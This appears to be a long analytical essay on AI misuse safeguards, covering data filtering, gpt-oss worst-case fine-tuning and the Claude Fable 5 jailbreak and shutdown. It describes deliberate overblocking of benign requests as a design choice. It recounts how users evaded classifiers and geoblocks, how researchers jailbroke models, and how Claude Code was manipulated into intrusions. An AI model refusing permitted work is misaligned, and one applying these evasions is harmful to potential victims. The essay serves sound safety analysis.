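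O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part may be finding good text to train on. The collection they used, together with related datasets and tests, cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien's team expects truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. This argument is strong for unpublished know-how but weaker for published science, since the team's collection included biology papers that an attacker could also gather.

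### What happens as models grow

Anthropic ran a similar experiment with a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training. This cut the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% and preserved its useful abilities. On a test with four options per question, a cut of that size would take a model from 55% to about 45%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

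Later work suggests that filtering has more effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their filter can remove individual tokens, so an article that mentions a disease in one sentence can keep the rest. An unfiltered model would need only about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train their largest token-filtered model to predict medical text equally well, compared with about one thirtieth when they filtered whole documents. The largest models with token filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their biology scores fell slightly.

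Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models mostly learn the general structure of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn specialised facts, which they can't get from text on other subjects.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK institute, tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of human language. They removed viral proteins from the data and trained models of up to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but just as much for other proteins. In the largest model, however, most of the loss came from one family of viruses, the only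 one for which the researchers could be confident that predictions had got worse.

Filtering was also easy to reverse in these models. Retraining the largest one on the missing sequences restored its performance for $47 to $79 and, by the usual estimate, took less than half a percent of the original training computation. The cost rose with model size, both in absolute terms and as a share of the original training. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for language models, where larger models needed proportionally less retraining. Their best filter was still harder to undo than a leading unlearning method, taking 13 times as many tokens. The largest of all these models had 6.9 billion parameters, so it is hard to say what either scaling trend would mean for a leading commercial model.

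A filter also has to catch nearly everything. In one test, Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the specialised text and left the rest in the training data. The filtered models then did as well on the forbidden subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training. Rathi and Radford found that a developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting it to remove more text, but this also removes more harmless material.

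### Filtering in released models

Several developers already filter the training data of models they release. Maiwald and colleagues cite the language models Llama 3, from Meta, and Gemma, from Google DeepMind. Among biological models, Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the open version of ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

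These releases give little evidence that the filters worked. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had published and found no precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the result. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* noted that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. But Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, studied Evo 2 with several research partners and found that harmful knowledge may persist inside the model, where common techniques can recover it. A developer who cites a filter without trying to recover the filtered capability has not yet shown that the model lacks it.

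### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025, it made a more serious attempt to show that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what the model could do after a determined attacker had modified it. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

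Playing this attacker, they trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, with little harm to its other abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, giving it a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity.

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, they also compared it with leading open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. On tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 in cybersecurity, and none completed a simulated network attack without hints.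 They concluded that releasing the model would add little to the risk from open models already available, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

That is an inability argument, and one of its tests shows that refusals don't count in it. On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline. In a safeguards argument, the zero would have counted in the model's favour. OpenAI instead based its case for this open model on the altered version, as the argument against refusals recommends. That case already rested on the assumption that attackers would remove the refusals, so a universal jailbreak for gpt-oss could not have weakened it.

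The case then depends on whether OpenAI found the most an attacker could get out of the model. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why it may not have. Their training data was small and covered only some of the relevant skills. They gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers had got better results by splitting work among several copies of a model. They didn't try to restore the text OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Attackers can keep trying to improve on all three for as long as copies of the model exist, using techniques nobody had in 2025.

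The study also relied on benchmarks alone and did not test how much the altered model helps a person. In biology, the model may have been only slightly below the threshold. A month earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and use other tools, as having reached the High level in that field. Another flaw errs on the side of caution, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the competing open models and so probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

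The study also includes a small test of filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous text from the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. The closed model o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved, did about equally well on biology tests. A fact that appears in a hundred documents will still appear in about fifty after such a cut, so this result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but it suggests that mild filtering may have no measurable effect. Wallace and colleagues infer that attackers may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology. That may be right for the halved datasets, but the comparison provides no evidence about text that OpenAI removed altogether.

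### Dual-use knowledge and cyber skill

Unlearning hazardous biology can easily damage a model's knowledge of harmless biology, because the two are hard to separate. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to shared vocabulary. A vaccine researcher and an attacker use the same technical terms, so a model processes their questions in much the same way at first and distinguishes them mainly in its later layers.

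Data filtering has the same problem, because one paper on how a virus spreads can help both a legitimate researcher and an attacker. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when developers target a broad domain rather than a narrow behaviour. A developer may therefore be able to remove virology but not just its dangerous part. This is roughly what we would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, and biologists would be affected most. Most other users may lose little. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed more than 8% of documents without measurable harm to the model's unrelated abilities.

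In cybersecurity there may be no separate body of dangerous knowledge to remove. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it, and both depend on programming skill. Most of gpt-oss's failures on OpenAI's cyber tests had general causes, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too soon on a promising approach. Extra training in cybersecurity barely helped. A model that gets better at long programming tasks will probably lose these weaknesses and become a better attacker, even if its developer has deleted every document about hacking from the training data.

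Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity papers from the training data of a model with 800 million parameters. But they measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers, which is weak evidence about whether a large model could break into a network.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers grants to researchers who test whether training can improve a model's defensive cybersecurity skills while adding little to its offensive ones. The company, which makes the open-weight model Inkling, suspects that some skills, such as detecting attacks and hardening systems, help defenders more than attackers. Unless something like this works, a developer who wants to rely on a model being unable to carry out cyberattacks may have to limit the model's programming ability, which is much of what customers pay for.

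### Models that look up or work out what is missing

A model whose training data was filtered to remove dangerous information can still use that information when it is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the abstract of the right paper. Filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the supplied text, so the two methods complement each other. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text.

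O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model with a search tool offers limited uplift in such cases, because the attacker could have used the same tool. This is convincing when the attacker needs a single fact, but less so when they have to find many papers, compare them and notice which are wrong. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a small comparison on a researcher's blog, gives an idea of how much of this work models can now do. Several models searched the literature and wrote a report on a laboratory method for preparing clinical samples, taking 3 to 27 minutes. A molecular biologist gave the best reports 85%.

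Those models had learned biology in the usual way, and a filtered model might lack the background to judge what it found. The test in *Deep Ignorance* can't settle this, because its questions were easy for anyone with the abstract. The developer of a closed model can reduce the problem by controlling which sources the search tool reaches, but the user of an open-weight model chooses the sources.

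A capable model might also use general reasoning to re-derive the facts that a filter removed. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) treats this as an open question. Specific experimental results should be harder to re-derive than general principles. A model may be able to reconstruct a principle from neighbouring fields, but often nobody could have predicted an experiment's result without doing it. The filtering experiments so far do little to settle the question, because their models were too small to reason well.

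### The cost to science and separate models for vetted users

The most obvious objection to removing knowledge is that legitimate scientists lose it as well. Refusals also get in their way. In a comparison on bede.im, Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about a laboratory method on biosecurity grounds, while the other models, including all the open-weight ones, answered it. The comparison used only one question and one grader, but according to the blog such refusals are common. However, a developer can lift a refusal for one user, or for everyone once it turns out to be a mistake, while putting knowledge back into a filtered model takes more training.

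O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data can still use information in its prompt. A developer could take advantage of this weakness by leaving sensitive biology out of the training data and connecting the model to a database of it only for trusted users.

Roland and colleagues suggest building one model with a large shared core and a small removable module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module learns from all of this text, but the core learns from only about half of it, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The core always learns from general text, and a random module occasionally runs too, so that the core learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can switch the virology module on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else.

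In an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language, switching a module off worked about as well as filtering the training data. Filtering would have needed five training runs to produce the five versions tested, while this method needed one. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, that run can provide 16 versions. The method also worked much better than filtering when labels were missing. When half of the specialised text was unlabelled, the model with its modules off was only as capable in the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering.

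Roland and colleagues tested how well the removal resists retraining with only about half a million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as many, and Roland and colleagues expect a more determined attacker to recover part of the knowledge. They have not tested models above 5 billion parameters, and they don't know whether the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot would weaken the separation between capabilities. They also concede that heavily overlapping capabilities may be impossible to separate by any method, so removable modules may do little to limit dangerous cybersecurity skills.

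Easy retraining matters less for a closed model, because the developer can refuse to retrain it on dangerous material. A universal jailbreak of the public version could then extract only what the core had learned, plus whatever the attacker supplied. But the version for vetted users would still contain the dangerous knowledge, so the developer would still need identity checks, monitoring and protection against theft of the weights to keep it from people who might misuse it.

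## Records of attempted misuse on deployed systems

The argument against refusals assumes that people who want to cause mass harm will find and use a universal jailbreak. In the records that developers and journalists have published of what people tried on deployed systems, users returned within days of a ban and got dangerous answers without any reported jailbreak. However, nobody has established that the users in the biology cases intended mass harm.

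### Scientists who evaded Anthropic's controls

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for biology that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic picked notable cases, so they are not typical of misuse. The company does not claim that the scientists meant harm, since much of the same work could lead to vaccines or medicines. In all five cases, the users got around Anthropic's block on customers from certain countries.

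The first case began in May 2026, when a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The classifier stopped every exchange about the application, but Anthropic investigated further because it was worried by the plan to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

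Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the networks that disguised the users' location, and informed the authorities and other AI companies. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities, and Claude wrote much of the code that diverted biology questions to more permissive models. Claude also helped edit the results of the chikungunya research, which had continued.

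In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from the company's weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. If that is right, the safeguards reduced the quality of the help as well as slowing the researcher down. But Anthropic cannot see what the researcher may have asked other companies' models.

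In the third case, an account resold access to more than a dozen customers, and one of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The application concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The classifiers let it through because it focused on weakening a virus.

In the last two cases, one researcher built a collection of venom molecules and a system for optimising them, and another redesigned toxins for a national research programme. The second researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in official progress reports. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, so they let through most of this work by experts on new compounds.

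None of the five case studies describes a universal jailbreak, so they do not support the premise that dangerous users will obtain one. But they do not make the safeguards look strong either. A scientist who can get useful help by disguising a location or describing the work as medical has little reason to look for a jailbreak. Anthropic concludes that a classifier that cannot identify the user's intent cannot both permit beneficial research and prevent harm, and that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biological capabilities.

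Investigators also have difficulty judging intent. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Dangerous answers without a jailbreak

*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, published in July 2026, of ChatGPT users who had asked how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI had detected or otherwise learned of hundreds of such users worldwide, and told the Journal that most of their questions concerned poisons. ChatGPT gave some of them instructions at the level of a high-school student, and experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities.

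OpenAI replied that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and tests them before release. It also said that it can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information, and that it informs the police when it considers a threat credible.

The problem may have come partly from a decision about how often the models should refuse. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 but lowered the rating that autumn, even though employees kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often because refusals would hinder health researchers.

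These users' intentions are unclear. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes that similar requests at other companies may have come from people testing the systems. Clymer and colleagues define an attempt as a project that takes more than two weeks, so hundreds of people asking questions can't be counted as hundreds of attempts in their sense. Neither Pearl nor The Decoder reports that any of the users made a weapon.

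Models also answer many requests for help with terrorism. In a pilot test published in July 2026, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The testers sent each request once, without a jailbreak. About a third of the replies gave help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. The models refused fully in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they warned about the danger and then answered.

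The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two thirds of those about operational security and certain kinds of planning. When the testers gave research instead of harm as the reason for a request, and changed nothing else, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. An attacker may therefore need only a plausible excuse. But most of the models were open-weight, so we can infer little from the averages about the classifiers that screen biology requests on the leading closed models.

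Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a list of more than 30 real plots and attacks in which someone used AI as an operational assistant. The cases are linked to more than 70 deaths, though AI did not necessarily cause them. Some of the help was mundane. Pearl mentions reports that members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, and says a good book would probably have helped them too.

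### Bans and police reports

A refusal or block also leaves a record of the request, which the developer can use to investigate the account, ban the user or inform the police. In the first of Anthropic's biology cases, one blocked request exposed a platform with dozens of users. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and that the same person's requests to edit status reports gave OpenAI evidence of a much larger operation.

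Monitoring can produce the same signal when the model answers, as it apparently did with some of the people who asked ChatGPT about poisons. A ban can then stop further questions, but the user already has the answer.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context. If a user has broken the rules badly enough, OpenAI closes the account and tries to close any others that belong to the same person. Staff investigate the most serious cases further, and the company notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

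These steps did not prevent a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), police alleged that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25. OpenAI had flagged and banned the suspect's account in June 2025. In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers did not contact the police because they had seen no credible and imminent planning. OpenAI discovered the suspect's second account only after the police released the suspect's name.

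OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for contacting the police, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account to the police. Nobody can know whether a referral in 2025 would have prevented the shooting, but the case shows that a developer can detect a dangerous person and still not act in a way that protects anyone.

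OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not disclose how many led to arrests or how the figure compares with earlier quarters. The company linked to news reports of two cases, neither involving a weapon of mass destruction. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. In the other, OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil. Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his questions. If so, the evidence does not show whether ChatGPT refused to answer them.

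A signal can also come too late. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic then banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that works without Claude.

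The records show that the signal has led to investigations, bans and at least one arrest, but not that it reliably stops a determined user. A ban that delays the operator of a covert platform by only a few days does little by itself, just as the five-day delay in the invented example removed little of the risk. Warning the authorities and other companies may help more, because they can act against the people behind the accounts.

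### Whether the attackers who matter are skilled and patient

Safeguards do the most good if attackers are unskilled and give up easily. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, September 2026) reports on a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy percent thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone develops a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. They saw the main threat as AI making such weapons accessible to less-skilled people and states.

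The people in Anthropic's biology cases had scientific training, access to laboratories or state funding, and some worked with Claude for weeks while hiding who they were. Anthropic considers openly stated malice a sign that a user is probably not very sophisticated. A developer that looks mainly for stated intent will therefore catch the attackers who are least likely to succeed.

The best-documented case of misuse by a skilled attacker is a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group manipulated Claude Code, a programming tool that can carry out tasks by itself, into attacking about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them.

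*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the group divided the work. People set the goals, while Claude scanned the targets, exploited a weakness, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through a victim's network. A person directed the final theft of data. The attackers thus got past the safeguards for long enough to do real damage, and later detection limited the campaign but did not prevent it.

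Among the attackers Anthropic has caught, skill only weakly predicts how dangerous an attacker is. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each a risk score based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential harm. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second, partly because less-skilled users had begun to use Claude inside networks they had broken into.

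These figures are somewhat uncertain because Claude graded users' skill from their requests and tool use, and the researchers included only accounts whose activity they could describe in detail. Better detection may also explain part of the increase. Still, dozens of medium-risk users used at least as many kinds of attack technique as the espionage group. The group stood out because of the software it had built around Claude, which let the model carry out one stage after another. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that anyone could download tools that reproduced much of that software.

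Persistence may matter more than skill. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account, which takes little skill. Anthropic describes another case in which criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the identity of the key's rightful owner would not have stopped them. The Decoder cites a study that found terrorist groups using jailbreaks on major chatbots, which suggests that some violent groups will use them when they have to.

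The records of cyberattacks clearly support the view that capable, persistent attackers get past safeguards. The support is much weaker in biology, where the records include expert users who evaded controls but no confirmed attacker who used a universal jailbreak to pursue mass harm. Neither field's records show how many casual attackers were stopped by refusals.

### Why the records cannot settle the question

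Developers choose which cases to publish, and they judge their own safeguards. Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries in its case studies, along with some of the biological agents and techniques, to protect the scientists, so outsiders cannot easily check its estimate of how much Claude helped. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing the number of bans or referrals by country. US federal law does not require AI companies to report requests about weapons. According to CybersecAsia, a bill introduced in June 2026 would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days.

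The records also leave out attackers the developer failed to detect. Apart from one case in which a company secretly copied a model's abilities, Anthropic's September report describes no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models. Attackers may have found these models too well protected, used them without getting caught, or preferred easier ones. An attacker whose jailbreak also fooled every monitor would be missing from the case studies, so the lack of universal jailbreaks in them is weak evidence that attackers don't have any.

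Gaps in the records also make safeguards look less useful than they are. Someone who never asks because they expect a ban leaves no record, and someone who gives up after one refusal may leave only a blocked request that nobody investigates.

People who run downloaded models leave no record with the developer either. Anthropic's report describes a China-based military researcher who ran a model on a private network alongside Claude. Anthropic could see this only because the researcher had connected the two projects. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, two open-weight models with their refusals removed complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests.

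The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence that safeguards work. If successes occur independently at the rates in the invented example, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is 51% with an unrestricted model and 91% with safeguards that attackers have to keep evading. Such a year is less than twice as likely with working safeguards as with none. It would be even more likely if the model gave attackers no help, but then the safeguards would have had nothing to prevent. Several years without a catastrophe would be stronger evidence if the models stayed the same, but developers keep replacing them with more capable ones.

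## A closed release: Claude Fable 5 and the June 2026 shutdown

In June 2026 the US government placed Claude Fable 5 under export controls because of a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had found. Anthropic had released the model to the public three days earlier, and the company responded to the controls by shutting it down worldwide. Anthropic had never said that its safeguards were unbreakable, so the dispute was mostly about how much the jailbreak had unlocked.

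### One model in two forms

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and turn them into working attacks without human help. It offered the model only to selected organisations that protect important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model.

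Anthropic hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, and on 9 June it judged that they were. It released one underlying model in two forms. It gave Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted, and it released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers on a large scale to train its own model.

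When these classifiers flag a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and at launch it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The fallback limits how much an attacker gains from a jailbreak. An attacker who fails to get past Fable 5's classifiers can still try Opus 4.8, which has weaker safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds only the difference in capability between the two models. That difference depends on the task. In tests that Anthropic ran without safeguards, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit for flaws in Firefox in 88.4% of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. When the task was to reproduce a known flaw from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. A jailbreak that unlocked exploit writing would therefore have given an attacker far more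 than one that only helped to reproduce known flaws.

A separate safeguard covers requests for help in building leading language models. At first, Fable 5 was to become less effective at this work without telling the user, but Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. When a fallback is visible, an attacker knows at once that an attempt has failed. Secrecy prevents this, but it also leaves honest users unable to tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's real ability.

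When these models launched, Anthropic began storing all traffic on them for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, so that it could detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread across many requests.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Because defenders and attackers do much of the same work, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. Prohibited requests include creating ransomware and sabotaging power or water systems. High-risk dual-use requests include writing exploits and breaking into a system to test it, which security professionals do every day with the owner's permission. Low-risk dual-use requests include finding flaws that other tools can already find. Benign requests include debugging and fixing known flaws.

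Anthropic wants the classifiers to block prohibited and high-risk requests and allow benign ones. But a classifier that blocks only what looks clearly dangerous will miss some dangerous requests, so Anthropic also has the classifiers block a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones. It calls this deliberate overblocking the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

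Suppose, using invented numbers, that users send a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier catches 90 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, or about 5,000. With a wide margin, it catches 99 but wrongly flags 5%, or about 50,000. Stopping nine more harmful requests therefore means about 45,000 more false alarms. Few companies could afford to refuse that many paying customers, but a wide margin is easier to justify if each of them gets an answer from a slightly weaker model.

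The margin also partly protects against jailbreaks. A trick that makes a request look slightly more innocent can get it past the classifier only if the request was already close to the boundary, and when the margin is wide, most requests near the boundary are harmless. A universal jailbreak would also get the dangerous requests beyond the margin past the classifier.

### What testers found before launch

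In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Details in the system card, the technical report published with the model, make this less impressive. Those hours, and about 100,000 attempts, went into a public competition to jailbreak Opus 4.8, protected by safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Testers found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on one of the simpler tasks. A smaller private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

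Anthropic also says the testers' work was harder because they could not automate attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. An ordinary paying customer with API access could do both. Anthropic partly made up for this with its own automated attacker, which could take up to 400 turns and start again when blocked. The attacker completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their normal safeguards.

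Professional testers at Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had engaged, got further. They found a method that led Opus 4.8, protected by Fable 5's safeguards, to exploit a flaw in Firefox. Adapting the method to the final version of the safeguards took five days. About five more days of work on a different technique produced no universal jailbreak.

The UK AI Security Institute made the most progress. Within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting flaws. In about two more days they extended it to longer tasks in which the model uses software tools, and the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long attack before the launch, but they were still trying. The institute cautioned that the results were interim, and that the hours its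 testers spent could not be compared with those in its other tests because the testers had to adapt their methods.

Whether the institute's jailbreak was already universal depends on the definition. FAR.AI's definition counts single answers, and the jailbreak may have come close to meeting it, although FAR.AI's own cheaper search later found no universal jailbreak on Fable 5. Anthropic's claim was about long tasks, which better indicate whether someone could carry out a real attack.

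Anthropic expected the safeguards to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". That delay alone may not reduce risk much, since a five-day delay removed only 15% of the risk in the invented example earlier. But most attackers are not top experts, and Anthropic also aimed to make any remaining jailbreak so slow and difficult to use that the company could detect the attacker before the damage spread. The tests measured the delay but provided little evidence about how well Anthropic would detect someone who had succeeded.

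### The order and the shutdown

The government imposed the export controls on Friday 12 June, after it learned of a report by the Amazon researchers. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

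Export controls were an odd response to a jailbreak. If Anthropic could have checked users' nationality, every American could have kept using Fable 5, including any who wanted to misuse it. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users did not need to jailbreak the cyber safeguards because Anthropic had already lifted them. Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June the government approved access to it for a group of US organisations, presumably because it trusted them. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public could use the model again the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

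The shutdown shows how much control a developer has over a closed model. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case promised to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 at once and brought it back with a new safeguard in less than three weeks. However, it acted under a government order over a jailbreak that another company had reported, and no developer can withdraw a model over a jailbreak that only attackers know about.

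### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix a serious flaw. Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and that weaker models could do the same things. They disagree about how serious the flaw was, but whether Anthropic refused to fix it is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

Anthropic's published evidence is almost all about how serious the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then reviewed the researchers' report with the government and Amazon, and trained a classifier to block the behaviour. This shows that the company could reduce the problem within weeks, but not whether it had been willing to do so before the government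 intervened.

Outside testers say such disagreements are common. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but contest their severity, decide alone when to update the safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Their article is about the industry in general and is not evidence that Anthropic refused anything in June. But it suggests how both accounts could be sincere, since a company that considers a jailbreak minor may put off a repair that an official considers urgent.

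The lifting of the controls doesn't show who was right either. The government may have accepted that the flaw was minor, or it may have been satisfied with the repair.

### Anthropic's uplift argument

Anthropic's defence was that the bypass by Amazon's researchers had unlocked nothing an attacker could not get elsewhere. It could not say that its safeguards had held, because the researchers had got past them, or that the underlying model was harmless, because it had added the safeguards precisely because the model was dangerous. The defence is an argument about uplift, and it works much like an inability argument for a single jailbreak.

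To support this claim, Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. Opus 4.8 is the most informative comparison because it would have received the request if the classifier had worked.

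If these results are right, the bypass added almost no risk, and the government stopped the model over something attackers could already do. The results also fit earlier test scores, in which Fable 5's underlying model was far ahead of Opus 4.8 at writing difficult exploits but only slightly ahead on known flaws.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Anthropic tested the flaws that Amazon reported, and the same technique might have led Fable 5 to harder ones that the weaker models would miss. The company wrote that the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest models, but a handful of examples cannot establish the most that a technique could achieve. How reliably each model succeeds also matters. A model that finds a flaw every time saves an attacker a great deal of work compared with one that finds it once in 50 attempts, even though both "can" find it.

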